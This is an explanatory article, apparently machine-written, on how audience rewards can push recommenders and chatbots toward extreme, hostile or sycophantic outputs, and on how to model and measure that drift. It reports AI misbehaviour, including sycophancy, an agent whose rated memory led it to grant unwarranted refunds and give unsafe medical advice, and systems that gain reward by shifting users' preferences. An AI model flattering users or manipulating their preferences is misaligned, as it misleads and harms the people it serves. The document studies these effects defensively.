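# How revenue and engagement rewards can push AI systems toward extreme outputs, and how to detect, measure and limit the drift

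## What it means for a learning system to drift toward extremes

Some AI systems keep learning from the people who use them. A social media feed adjusts to what its readers click, and a chatbot's maker may retrain it on answers that users marked with a heart. When more extreme material draws more response, repeated updates can make a system's output more partisan, hostile or flattering, or less true, than it was at launch.

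Suppose an AI program runs an account that comments on local news. Every morning it writes ten posts. At night the operator's software counts the replies, keeps the two posts that drew the most, and trains the program to write more like them. If angry posts draw a few more replies than calm ones, the two it keeps will on average be a little angrier than the ten, and the program will tend to write slightly angrier posts the next day, even though the operator never asked for them. After some months the account may read quite differently from the one the operator launched, although no single day's change was large enough to notice.

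The replies in this example are an *audience reward*, which is any signal of audience response (clicks, reactions, return visits, votes, revenue) that a system's updates aim to increase. *Engagement* is recorded audience activity, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares, time spent or return visits. It becomes an audience reward only when someone trains a system to increase it, so a newspaper that only counts its readers has engagement figures but no audience reward. The operator presumably wants an account that people find worth reading, and replies are a *proxy* for that, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers or users want. The example is also a *feedback loop*, a cycle in which outputs draw a response, the response updates the system, and the updated system produces the next outputs.

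*Extremity* is how far an output lies from a stated reference point on a stated scale. *Drift* is a sustained change over successive updates in the distribution of a system's outputs (the whole spread of what it produces, not one bad post), measured against a fixed baseline. A fixed baseline makes it possible to see small changes add up. If the account's average hostility is 2 on a ten-point scale at launch and rises by a tenth of a point each week, comparing each week with the one before will only ever show a rise of a tenth of a point, while comparing week thirty with launch will show a rise from 2 to 5.

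In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested a setup much like the news account, using simulated readers. A language model wrote two posts about a news article, a second language model playing twenty different personas chose between them, and El and Zou trained the first model on whichever post the majority preferred. They used 1,024 articles but retrained the model only once, so the experiment covers one round of the loop.

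### How audience response reaches the system

A recommender chooses which existing items to show each person, and in what order. Its output is the feed, so drift means a change in the mix of items it shows. Engineers train the model on logs of what people did with the items they saw, and it learns to predict those actions for new items. X (2026) published code for its "For You" feed, in which a model uses a person's past engagement to predict the probability of fifteen actions on each candidate post, including a like, a reply, a click and a block. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results to get the post's score, and shows the highest-scoring posts.

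X's formula gives negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports, so its score is a better measure than raw attention. But it has only one term for replies, so thanks and abuse count the same. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) points out that people sometimes engage with content they find offensive or enraging. The feed also shapes what people do, and what they do becomes training data for the next version of the model. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) treats this feedback loop as a basic property of recommender systems.

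Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train systems that write text rather than rank existing items. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Engineers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing a paid annotator two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and use these choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores how well people would like an answer to a given prompt. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Because the annotator only compares the two answers, the reward model learns to give a higher score to the one that looked better, even if both are wrong.

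A reward model is itself a proxy for quality, and training can optimize it too far. Lambert describes the usual pattern, in which the score keeps climbing while real quality first improves and then declines. Engineers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference model*, and subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the new model moves away from it. They usually measure that movement by *KL divergence*. To estimate it, they have the new model write many texts, divide each text's probability under the new model by its probability under the reference model, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. Zero means that the two models behave identically. If every text the new model writes is exactly twice as probable under it as under the reference model, the divergence is 0.69 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. KL divergence measures how far a model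 has moved but not in which direction, so a model that has become much ruder can have the same divergence as one that has become much more polite.

Training on the reactions of ordinary users works in much the same way, except that users supply the judgements instead of annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with its Meta AI chatbot. A reward model, trained on a million examples from live conversations, estimated the probability that an answer would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message. Meta used its score alongside two more conventional reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Unlike annotators, who compare two answers using guidelines, users see a single answer, have no guidelines, and rarely react. About 0.1 percent of answers receive a heart, and Han and colleagues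 counted the rest as negatives. Hearts are also concentrated in certain contexts, such as companionable chat and the friendly close of a conversation. The finished reward model appeared to be poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, as might be expected given that users were not asked to check the facts.

In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to advertising, also at Meta. Their model, AdLlama, suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. To train its reward model, they took past ads that differed only in wording and marked the version with the higher click rate as preferred. In effect, thousands of Facebook users rated each ad by clicking or scrolling past.

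Neither project was the first of its kind. In 2023 the neighbourhood network Nextdoor was already using a language model to write material that members were more likely to click. *Let AI Entertain You* (2023), which describes that work, notes that ordinary training on human feedback aims at following instructions, not at engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a simpler method that the chatbot company Chai used the same year. Its chatbot wrote several candidate replies, and a reward model built from user behaviour picked the one to send, leaving the chatbot's parameters unchanged. This kind of selection shifts the output once, and the shift continues only if the operator retrains the reward model or the chatbot on the conversations that follow.

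### Extreme in what respect

A system's output can be extreme in its political stance, hostility, risk (encouraging people to do dangerous things), falsehood or flattery. Researchers call the flattery *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear, through agreement, praise or validation, even when this is inaccurate or against their interests. For political stance, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested two news rankings on left- and right-leaning readers. One ranking was based on clicks alone, while the other was personalized and also rewarded more active engagement. Under the second ranking, clicks on extreme items from the reader's own side rose by about 20 percent, mostly replacing clicks on centrist news.

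A system that drifts on one scale need not drift on another. El and Zou trained two small open models on their simulated readers' choices and comments, then used another model to check the resulting social media posts for problems. Meta's Llama model encouraged unsafe behaviour in 1.37 percent of its posts, up from 0.98, while the share with disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. Alibaba's Qwen model got worse on both, and its disinformation rate nearly tripled, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. With 1,024 test articles, Llama's rise in unsafe encouragement is only about four posts, which is weak evidence of a change. Its fall in disinformation is about twenty-three posts, which is harder to attribute to chance. An operator who tracked only disinformation would have concluded that audience training was good for Llama and bad for Qwen.

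The opinions of a system's users can also change. In the simulations in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, a feed that ignored diversity drove users' opinions toward extreme values. Drift is a change in the system's outputs, and either change can happen without the other, so the two need to be measured separately.

### What drift is easily confused with

A chatbot can be hostile, or dull and repetitive, for reasons other than its reward. The invented figures below, on the same ten-point hostility scale, distinguish four cases.

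| Case | At launch | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Drift toward extremes | Average 2 | Average 5, after a steady rise |
| Extreme from the start | Average 5 | Average 5 |
| Loss of variety | Posts range from 0 to 5, average 2 | Nearly every post close to 2 |
| Random wandering | Average 2 | Average 3 in one run, 1 in another |

A language model can produce extreme outputs before any audience has responded to it. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), language models received thirty tweets by a real user and replied to others as that user might. The models, especially the larger ones, often wrote replies more toxic than the user's own tweets. The exaggeration came from the models and their prompts, since nothing rewarded them for getting reactions. Without a record of such an agent's first week, an auditor who examined it six months after launch could not tell whether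 it had drifted.

Loss of variety is a change in how widely a system's outputs are spread, which is different from a change in how extreme they are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) documents both a single model repeating itself and different models giving similar answers to open-ended requests. According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), researchers most consistently trace this loss of variety to post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on general text, which includes RLHF. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are too varied for their task, depending on the model and the dataset, and that further training could correct too much or too little variety. Post-training can both narrow a model's outputs and shift them, so loss of variety and extremity may well occur together. Sameness is still poor evidence of extremity,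 because outputs can converge on something bland. Outputs can also grow more extreme and more varied at once, as when a feed sends left-leaning readers further left and right-leaning readers further right while the average stance stays the same.

Random wandering is the hardest of these to rule out, and the word "drift" adds to the confusion. Biologists use it for changes in gene frequency that happen by chance alone, and call a steady push in one direction "directional selection". Drift toward extremes under an audience reward is closer to directional selection, but the biologists' method for telling the two apart still applies. Ahern (2016), in *Evolutionary forces in language change*, compared the history of competing linguistic forms with a null model, a calculation of how their frequencies would fluctuate if nothing favoured either form. Only change that the null model cannot plausibly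 produce counts as evidence of selection.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied Moltbook, a social network whose more than two million members are all AI agents. They compared the early and late halves of each agent's posts and found modest shifts in content, with no common direction. They then tested whether an agent's next posts became more like its earlier posts with the most votes and less like those with the fewest. The results were almost the same when they shuffled the votes at random among the posts. The agents' writing therefore changed over time, but the votes had no detectable effect on what they wrote next. The study did not examine what happens when an operator retrains agents on their votes, so it is not evidence that such retraining would be harmless.

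### Why firms reward audience response

Cost is one reason to train on clicks and hearts instead of paid human preference data. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for preference data costs about $500,000, with delivery over about six weeks, and much of the early data may be unusable. A service collects clicks and hearts in its normal operation, and with enough use even a rare signal provides plenty of data. Han and colleagues had 100,000 hearts in their training set, which at one heart per thousand answers implies roughly a hundred million answers.

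The signals are also closely tied to revenue. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 American advertisers, Jiang and colleagues found that AdLlama raised click rates by 6.7 percent over a model trained to imitate well-written ads. They expected the industry's worldwide revenue to reach $513 billion in 2025. They concede that even advertisers value clicks only as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to provide a steady training signal. Han and colleagues chose the heart partly because it correlated with user retention. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is a correlation, and people who like chatbots would probably leave hearts and come back anyway.

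Annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and Han and colleagues object that annotators' judgements may not match what millions of users value. Discarding audience signals altogether loses real information about whether a product is useful to people.

An operator, or anyone who has to judge one, therefore faces two questions. The first is whether the reward pushes outputs toward extremes, and on which scales. The second is whether the operator can measure that push and keep it within a limit. The answer to the first depends on the audience and on what the reward counts. The news account turned angry only because angry posts drew more replies than calm ones. With a different audience, or a reward that counted something other than replies, the same loop could have made it kinder.

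## Tracing the feedback loop and predicting where it leads

To predict where a system is heading, an operator can start by diagramming its feedback loop. The diagram needs to show who responds to the outputs, what the operator records of the response, what that record changes, and how often. For the news account, readers respond, the software records their replies, overnight training changes the program, and the cycle takes a day. This diagram reveals that the training data omit the opinions of readers who dislike a post and leave without replying.

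The hardest fact to establish is usually what the record of audience response changes. The response can enter a system through ranking scores, model weights, stored memory or staff decisions, and one system may use several of these.

### Four channels

A recommender's feed can shift even if nobody retrains the model, because a person's latest clicks are an input to the next ranking score. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X's 2026 system uses no hand-designed features. Any preference for angry posts would therefore lie in the learned predictions, so an auditor should not expect to find a line of code that favours them.

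A published scoring formula isn't enough to predict reach either. Twitter, now X, released its formula in 2023, which gave paying subscribers a boost. The Knight First Amendment Institute, in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, pointed out that the boost could have raised their reach less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the tweet. A score affects reach only through a loop between users and the algorithm, so Twitter would have needed an experiment to measure the actual increase.

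Training on users' reactions can also change a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers, trains its models this way. Its *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a cycle that collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from people's use of the current version, turns them into a reward, and produces a new version every five hours. At that pace, ten rounds take about two days, compared with most of a year for monthly retraining. For Tab, a feature that suggests code, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step. A fast loop need not be harmful. Training on users' responses made Tab less intrusive, with the new model making 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and achieving a 28 percent higher acceptance rate.

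An agent can learn from its audience without any change to its weights if its software stores past exchanges with their ratings and puts relevant ones into the prompt for the next task. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer service agent with such a memory for 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, and from then on it followed a rule of thumb that refunds bring high ratings.

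Ten queries in one simulation are weak evidence about timing. But Shao and colleagues also wrote memories by hand for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60 percent of cases, leading models took actions that past ratings favoured but that went against the interests of users or the business. One model, whose memory contained well-received reassurance, advised a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Without the memories, no model did anything unsafe. The change was more gradual when models trained on tasks they had generated themselves, which alters their weights. An operator whose agent has a memory should therefore watch for sudden changes as well as gradual ones.

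Staff can also close the feedback loop by hand. A team runs an A/B test, showing different versions of a system to random groups of users, and releases the version with the highest engagement. If the team does this every month, it repeatedly selects for engagement, even if no training algorithm uses engagement as a reward.

The same signal can influence both how a system is trained and which version is released. Han and colleagues trained on hearts and also used their heart-predicting reward model to forecast the results of A/B tests. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. They propose using this score, together with checks on factuality, safety and other qualities, to decide which versions to release. An auditor who read only the training code would miss this second use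 of hearts.

### Why outputs drift

A feedback loop pushes outputs toward extremes when more extreme outputs earn more reward on average, the outputs vary enough for the audience to favour some over others, and the updates make rewarded outputs more common. On Moltbook, votes had no detectable effect on what agents wrote next, so even if voters had strongly preferred extreme posts, their votes would not have made the agents' writing more extreme.

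A small model turns these conditions into a forecast. Suppose that the extremity *x* of a system's outputs follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *m* and variance *v*, and that each output earns a reward of *s* times *x*. In each round, the update multiplies the probability of every output by exp(*bsx*), where *b* is the strength of the update, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The exponent of the original bell curve is −(*x* − *m*)²/2*v*. Adding *bsx* and completing the square gives −(*x* − *m* − *bsv*)²/2*v* plus a constant, which describes another bell curve with the same variance. Its mean is

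*m* + *bsv*.

Each condition supplies one factor: *s* is how steeply reward rises with extremity, *v* is how much the outputs vary, and *b* is how strongly the updates keep what the audience rewarded. If any factor is zero, the mean does not change. If *s* is negative, the outputs become milder. The two news rankings tested on left- and right-leaning readers rewarded different things, so they probably differed in *s*.

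Take *m* = 0, *v* = 1 and *bs* = 0.2. In each round, an output then becomes 22 percent more common relative to one that is one unit less extreme. The mean rises to 1 after five rounds and 2 after ten. The share of outputs above 3 grows far faster, from 0.13 percent at launch to 2.3 percent after five rounds and 15.9 percent after ten, nearly 120 times the starting share. If most of the harm comes from the most extreme outputs, a moderate rise in the average can accompany a very large rise in harm.

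For small updates, the mean extremity moves by about *b* times the covariance between extremity and reward, which measures how much they rise and fall together. This holds even if outputs don't follow a bell curve, and real outputs rarely do. An operator can estimate the covariance from a sample of outputs with known responses. It also reflects indirect causes. If readers reward long posts, and long posts are on average more hostile, hostility will rise even though no reader wanted more of it.

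The exponential in the update rule follows from a standard model of choice. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when developers retrain a model on outputs that its users picked. Its main example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users enlarge the one they like, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. Later models can then learn from these pictures even if nobody decided to train on user reactions.

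Ferbach and colleagues assume that people choose each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(reward). They prove that, in the limit of many candidates, retraining on these choices multiplies each output's probability by exp(reward), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The effect is weaker with fewer candidates. If users choose among four pictures, for example, no picture can become more than four times as probable in one round. In the many-candidate limit, *t* rounds have the same result as one run of RLHF in which the penalty on distance from the starting model has weight 1/*t*. Ten rounds therefore move the model as far as one run with a tenth of the penalty, so limiting the movement in each round does not by itself limit the total.

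Assuming constant variance lets the drift continue forever, because a bell curve has endless tails and the model never runs out of more extreme outputs to select. A real system has only the outputs it produces. If an operator kept reweighting the same thousand posts from launch, the most extreme would lie at about 3.2, and the mean could never pass it. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward has a ceiling, the average of exp(reward) rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, and the variance shrinks to zero as the outputs crowd together near the ceiling. Drift can continue beyond the launch range only if something supplies new variety, such as the randomness in how language models write, new topics in the news, or engineers who try new prompts.

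### When drift stops

Many audiences like some spice but not an unlimited amount. Suppose that reward peaks at a level *p* and falls away on both sides with curvature *c*, so that an output earns −*c*(*x* − *p*)²/2. The same reweighting then moves the mean by the fraction

*bcv* / (1 + *bcv*)

of its distance from *p*. With *bcv* = 0.25, the fraction is one fifth. A mean that starts at 0 with a peak at 2 moves by 0.4, then 0.32, then 0.26, and eventually settles at 2. Each round also narrows the spread of outputs, and the calculation assumes that fresh exploration restores it. Without exploration the mean still approaches 2, but more slowly, reaching 1.43 after ten rounds instead of 1.79.

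The peak may move as people get used to what they see. A post that shocked them in January may bore them in June. The table gives the mean for three invented audiences, all of which prefer a level of 2 at launch. The first audience keeps that preference. In the second, the preferred level rises by half a point for every point that the mean rises. In the third, it is always 2 points above the mean.

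| Rounds | Peak fixed at 2 | Peak moves half as far as the mean | Peak stays 2 ahead of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.34 | 1.64 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 2.61 | 4.00 |
| 20 | 1.98 | 3.51 | 8.00 |
| Eventually | 2 | 4 | No limit |

These systems would look almost the same to an operator after two rounds, so the speed of early drift is a poor guide to where it will end. The operator can predict that better by checking whether each step is smaller than the last and whether the audience's preferred level is moving.

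In every column of the table, the next value equals (1 + *k*) times the current value plus a constant. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) analysed the same rule for a person's interest in an item that a recommender keeps showing. Interest settles if *k* is between −2 and 0, and grows exponentially if *k* is positive, unless it starts exactly at the balance point. The table uses *k* values of −0.2, −0.1 and 0, and zero is the borderline at which drift continues at a steady pace. Drift would accelerate if the preferred level moved more than one point for each point the mean moved.

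Jiang and colleagues also proved results for interests that change partly by chance. They call a person's interest degenerate if its distance from the starting point has no upper bound. Roughly, this happens if there is a level above which interest always has some chance of rising further and below which it always has some chance of falling further. A degenerate interest may still return to the middle from time to time. It moves to one extreme permanently if, in addition, each step is limited in size and the average push outward stays above some minimum once interest is far from the middle. Another theorem covers people who respond only when their interest exceeds a threshold that moves as they respond. Their interest is still degenerate if it keeps moving enough and the threshold eventually moves no further than interest does at each step. All these theorems rest on assumptions about how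 people react, which Jiang and colleagues did not test on real users.

Their simulation compared five recommenders, each showing five items at a time from a pool of 100. Users' interests drifted under all five, slowest when the recommender chose at random and fastest when it had exact information about which items would change the user's interest most. Better prediction can therefore speed up drift. Adding a little noise to a recommender with perfect information about the user's interests also made drift faster, because it turned up items that reinforced themselves more quickly. Only larger amounts of noise slowed drift. Steadily adding new items to the pool helped more, stopping drift for the random recommender and for two designed to try unfamiliar items, but not for the two with perfect information.

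Performative prediction, a theory that dates from 2020, gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles even though each model changes the training data for the next. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) sets out a central result. Let ε measure how much the data change for a given change in the model. Let γ be the minimum curvature of the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce), and let β be a bound on how quickly the slope of that loss can change. Repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if

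ε < γ/β.

At a stable point, developers who retrain on the data their model brings about get the same model back. For a model that predicts the audience's preferred level with squared error as its loss, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. The table shows the same boundary, since the system settles when the audience moves half a point per point but not when it moves one for one. The theorem requires a bowl-shaped loss, which large neural networks don't have. For a chatbot or a modern feed, it therefore explains what makes settling more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

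A system can also settle into a bad state. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), a prediction that a student will do badly in an exam discourages the student from studying, which lowers the grade. The prediction then looks accurate, and retraining has no error to correct. The paper also describes a case in which ε is between half of γ/β and γ/β, so retraining converges, but to the point with the highest possible loss on the data the model itself brings about. A feed whose figures have been flat for two years may have stopped drifting only after becoming much too extreme.

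### When the audience changes

In the reweighting model with a fixed peak, only the outputs change. But engagement can also rise because the audience has changed. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. The system may attract different users, as when inflammatory articles draw readers with extreme views and drive away moderates, or its existing users may come to want different things. In both cases, engagement can rise without the system serving its original users any better.

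An operator can distinguish a changed audience from changed outputs by showing some launch-day outputs to a sample of today's users. If they respond differently from users at launch, the audience (or the world around it) has changed.

Krueger and colleagues asked when a learning system comes to exploit its influence on its own inputs. In one test, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lost it half a point in the current round but gained it a full point in the next. Training counted only the current round's points, so the program should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. The researchers then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs trained this way often learned to cooperate, because those that had cooperated earlier were receiving the extra points when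 the researchers compared scores.

Repeated A/B testing has a similar structure. A recommender may train only on the next click, but staff who compare versions after a month will tend to pick one that has made its users click more, whether by serving them better or by changing them. Krueger and colleagues found a comparable effect in a simulated news recommender. Selection among copies of the recommender made its predictions accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further, and the audience typically ended up as a single type of reader. The simulation assumed that recommendations influence readers, so the result is evidence that selection can amplify such an influence, but not that real readers are so easy to change. Rotating the copies among separate environments, so that no copy benefited from its own earlier influence, largely removed the problem in simpler tests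 but did not work well in the news simulation.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how much this kind of change could harm users. They compared a recommender that maximized immediate engagement with one that maximized engagement over a longer period. In their simulation, people with certain preferences chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The long-term recommender earned more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71, and moved users' preferences strongly toward one spot. When Carroll and colleagues valued the chosen items by users' initial preferences, the short-term recommender scored 1.99 and the long-term one −0.08, which means the long-term recommender's users ended up engaging with items that were, on the whole, worthless by their original standards.

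They also trained a long-term recommender whose reward included the value of its items under users' original preferences and under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. Engagement fell to 5.28, but the items' value under users' original preferences rose to 6.21. Their method predicts preference shifts from logs of past behaviour, so an operator could in principle run it before releasing a new recommender. The evidence comes entirely from simulated users, in a setting the researchers designed so that shifting preferences would increase the recommender's reward. With real users, the method would also need a correct account of how preferences lead to choices, which is difficult to check because nobody observes preferences directly.

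A change in the audience is harder to undo than a change in the outputs. If a feed has become too hostile, its operator can restore the launch version within a day, provided someone kept a copy. But the moderate readers who left may not return, and those who stayed may still prefer what they have become used to. If so, the reward for hostility will be steeper than it was at launch, or the audience's preferred level of hostility will be higher, and the restored version will drift faster under the same update rule.

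## Scoring how extreme the outputs are

To find out whether a system has become more extreme, its operator has to give each output a number. The operator must choose a scale, a reference point, a scorer and a summary statistic, in that order, and should then keep all four unchanged, because a change of method can look like drift.

### The scale and the reference point

Each kind of extremity needs its own scale. For the experiment in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, which compared two news rankings, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues scored each item's political stance as −2 (extreme left), −1, 0 (centre), 1 or 2 (extreme right). Hostility runs in only one direction, so a scale from 0 to 10 will do, and a yes-or-no label may be enough for falsehood. Stance also depends on the topic. Participants who called themselves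 moderate in general quite often took an extreme position on a particular issue, so averaging an account's stance across topics could hide an extreme position on one of them.

A scale also needs to distinguish extreme positions from less extreme ones on the same side. D'Ignazi and colleagues took each item's stance from Ground.news, a website that sorts news outlets into seven political categories, and merged those into five. Outlets labelled "Left" and "Far Left" both became −2, so a feed's score would not change if it replaced "Left" outlets with "Far Left" ones.

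The usual reference point for political stance is the centre of the scale, but for flattery it can be human behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often.

A model's own neutral answer can also serve as the reference point. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked each model 30 times whether something, such as cleaning up after pets, was good or bad. They kept the topics on which at least 80 percent of the answers agreed, then asked again as a user who preferred the opposite. They counted a reversal if the model now sided with the user. This method works for questions with no right answer, but the reference point can move. If an update made a model's neutral answers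 more extreme and the model held to them, it would have no reversals. An operator should therefore store the neutral answers from launch and compare later versions with those as well.

### Choosing a scorer

Human raters are the natural standard for hostility and flattery, but a single rater is a poor instrument. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, asked 106 researchers to rate how sycophantic 24 described behaviours were. They measured reliability on a scale where 1 means that ratings depend only on the behaviour and not on who rates it. One expert's ratings scored 0.184, and the average of all 106 scored 0.960. The standard formula for averaging *k* raters, each with reliability *r*, is

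*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

It reproduces the 0.960 and gives 0.69 for ten experts and 0.80 for eighteen.

A narrower question needs fewer raters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), three team members judged whether each of 299 chatbot answers agreed with the user inappropriately. Each pair of raters gave the same judgment on 91 to 97 percent of the answers. They had discussed their disagreements first, so independent raters would probably match less often.

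Source labels take much less work, since one label covers everything an outlet publishes. But they miss any change within an outlet, and text written by an AI system has no outlet to label. Readers may also see an item differently from its label. When D'Ignazi and colleagues asked participants to place the article they had clicked, the answers broadly matched the labels, but participants often took extreme items for moderate ones.

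A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score new text. It takes little compute to run, but may work poorly on text unlike its examples. Jiang, Li and colleagues trained several to recognise a reversal from the chatbot's answer alone, and measured how often a reversed answer scored higher than an unreversed one. The best classifier averaged 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. A smaller one reached 67 percent on the model family it was trained on and 60 percent on other families.

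An LLM judge needs only written instructions. In the same test, two small language models acting as judges scored only 59 and 54 percent. The task was unusually hard because the judges saw neither the question nor the model's neutral answer, and the researchers had told the chatbots not to mention the user's preference. An operator who has both the neutral answer and the one being judged can compare them.

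Judges do better with more information. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a judge that first determines whether the user's claim is sound, then classifies how the answer responds to it. It matched the majority of the human raters on 275 of the 299 answers, or 92 percent.

### Checking a scorer against people

In all 24 of its errors, that judge flagged an answer that most of the human raters had accepted. It therefore reported inappropriate agreement in 52 percent of answers, while the raters found it in 44 percent.

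Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out how such errors distort a rate. Let θ be the true rate of sycophantic answers, *q*₁ the share of those that the judge flags, and *q*₀ the share of all other answers that it correctly passes. The judge then reports a rate of

*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀).

For the 299 answers, *q*₁ was 1 and *q*₀ was 0.857. If the same values held for a chatbot whose true rate rose from 2 to 4 percent, the judge would report a rise from 16.0 to 17.7 percent, and a doubling would look like a minor change. Solving for θ gives a corrected rate,

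θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s for imperfect medical tests. The operator estimates *q*₀ and *q*₁ from a sample of outputs labeled by people. If the judge is only slightly better than guessing, the denominator is close to zero and the corrected rate becomes very unstable.

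The correction can also go wrong if the error rates were measured on another system's outputs. In their main test, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recorded inappropriate agreement in only 0.18 percent of one model's answers, so their judge's 14 percent rate of wrongly flagging acceptable answers can't hold everywhere. When Fiedler compared two models on biology questions, the correction's denominator for one judge was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Using one model's error rates for both can lead people to conclude with confidence that the better model is worse. An updated chatbot is in effect a different model, so people should label a fresh sample from each major version.

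The judge has to stay the same. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had three language models apply a questionnaire to 838 conversations, some with a chatbot instructed to challenge the user. On a five-point scale, Claude gave that chatbot an average of 2.34 and Gemini gave it 2.77. An operator who switched from Claude to Gemini halfway through the year would record a rise of 0.43 points even though the chatbot had not changed. If a vendor withdraws a judge, the operator can use the replacement to rescore stored outputs from launch.

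A judge may also share the system's biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". If an operator used such rules both to train a chatbot and to measure it, an increase in flattery would look like improvement. The researchers deliberately chose values likely to cause this problem, and rules for randomly chosen values had no consistent effect. Still, agreement between two judges is only weak evidence that their scores are accurate, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

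The check against people should cover the quality the operator wants to measure. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label AI agents' posts on Moltbook. They tested it on posts that carried a machine-readable trading code, and its labels matched the code nearly perfectly. But the model also labelled hostility, which is much harder to recognise than trading posts.

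### Summary statistics

Once each output has a score *x* and the operator has fixed a reference point *r*, the simplest summary is the average distance between them:

extremism = mean of |*x* − *r*|.

D'Ignazi and colleagues define audience extremism this way, with *r* = 0 and *x* as the stance of each item that users clicked within a window, such as the latest 200 clicks. Their second measure is

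polarization = mean stance clicked by right-leaning users − mean stance clicked by left-leaning users.

Centrist users count toward extremism but not toward polarization. A third useful summary is the tail share, the fraction of outputs at or beyond a threshold *c*:

tail share = share of outputs with |*x* − *r*| ≥ *c*.

The absolute value keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling each other out. The table shows hypothetical clicks by 50 left-leaning and 50 right-leaning readers, ordered from stance −2 to stance +2.

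| | At launch | Later, each side reads its own extreme | Later, everyone reads both extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning readers' clicks | 10, 15, 20, 5, 0 | 28, 8, 10, 2, 2 | 15, 5, 10, 5, 15 |
| Right-leaning readers' clicks | 0, 5, 20, 15, 10 | 2, 2, 10, 8, 28 | 15, 5, 10, 5, 15 |
| Mean stance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Tail share (threshold 2) | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Polarization | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0 |

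An operator who tracked only the mean stance would see no change, even though clicks on the most extreme items have tripled. Extremism and tail share both show the change but can't distinguish the two later cases, which polarization clearly separates.

Clicks measure what the audience consumed. To measure the feed, an operator should apply the same formulas to all the items shown, whether or not anyone clicked them. If extremism rises among clicked items but not among shown ones, the audience is choosing differently from a similar mix.

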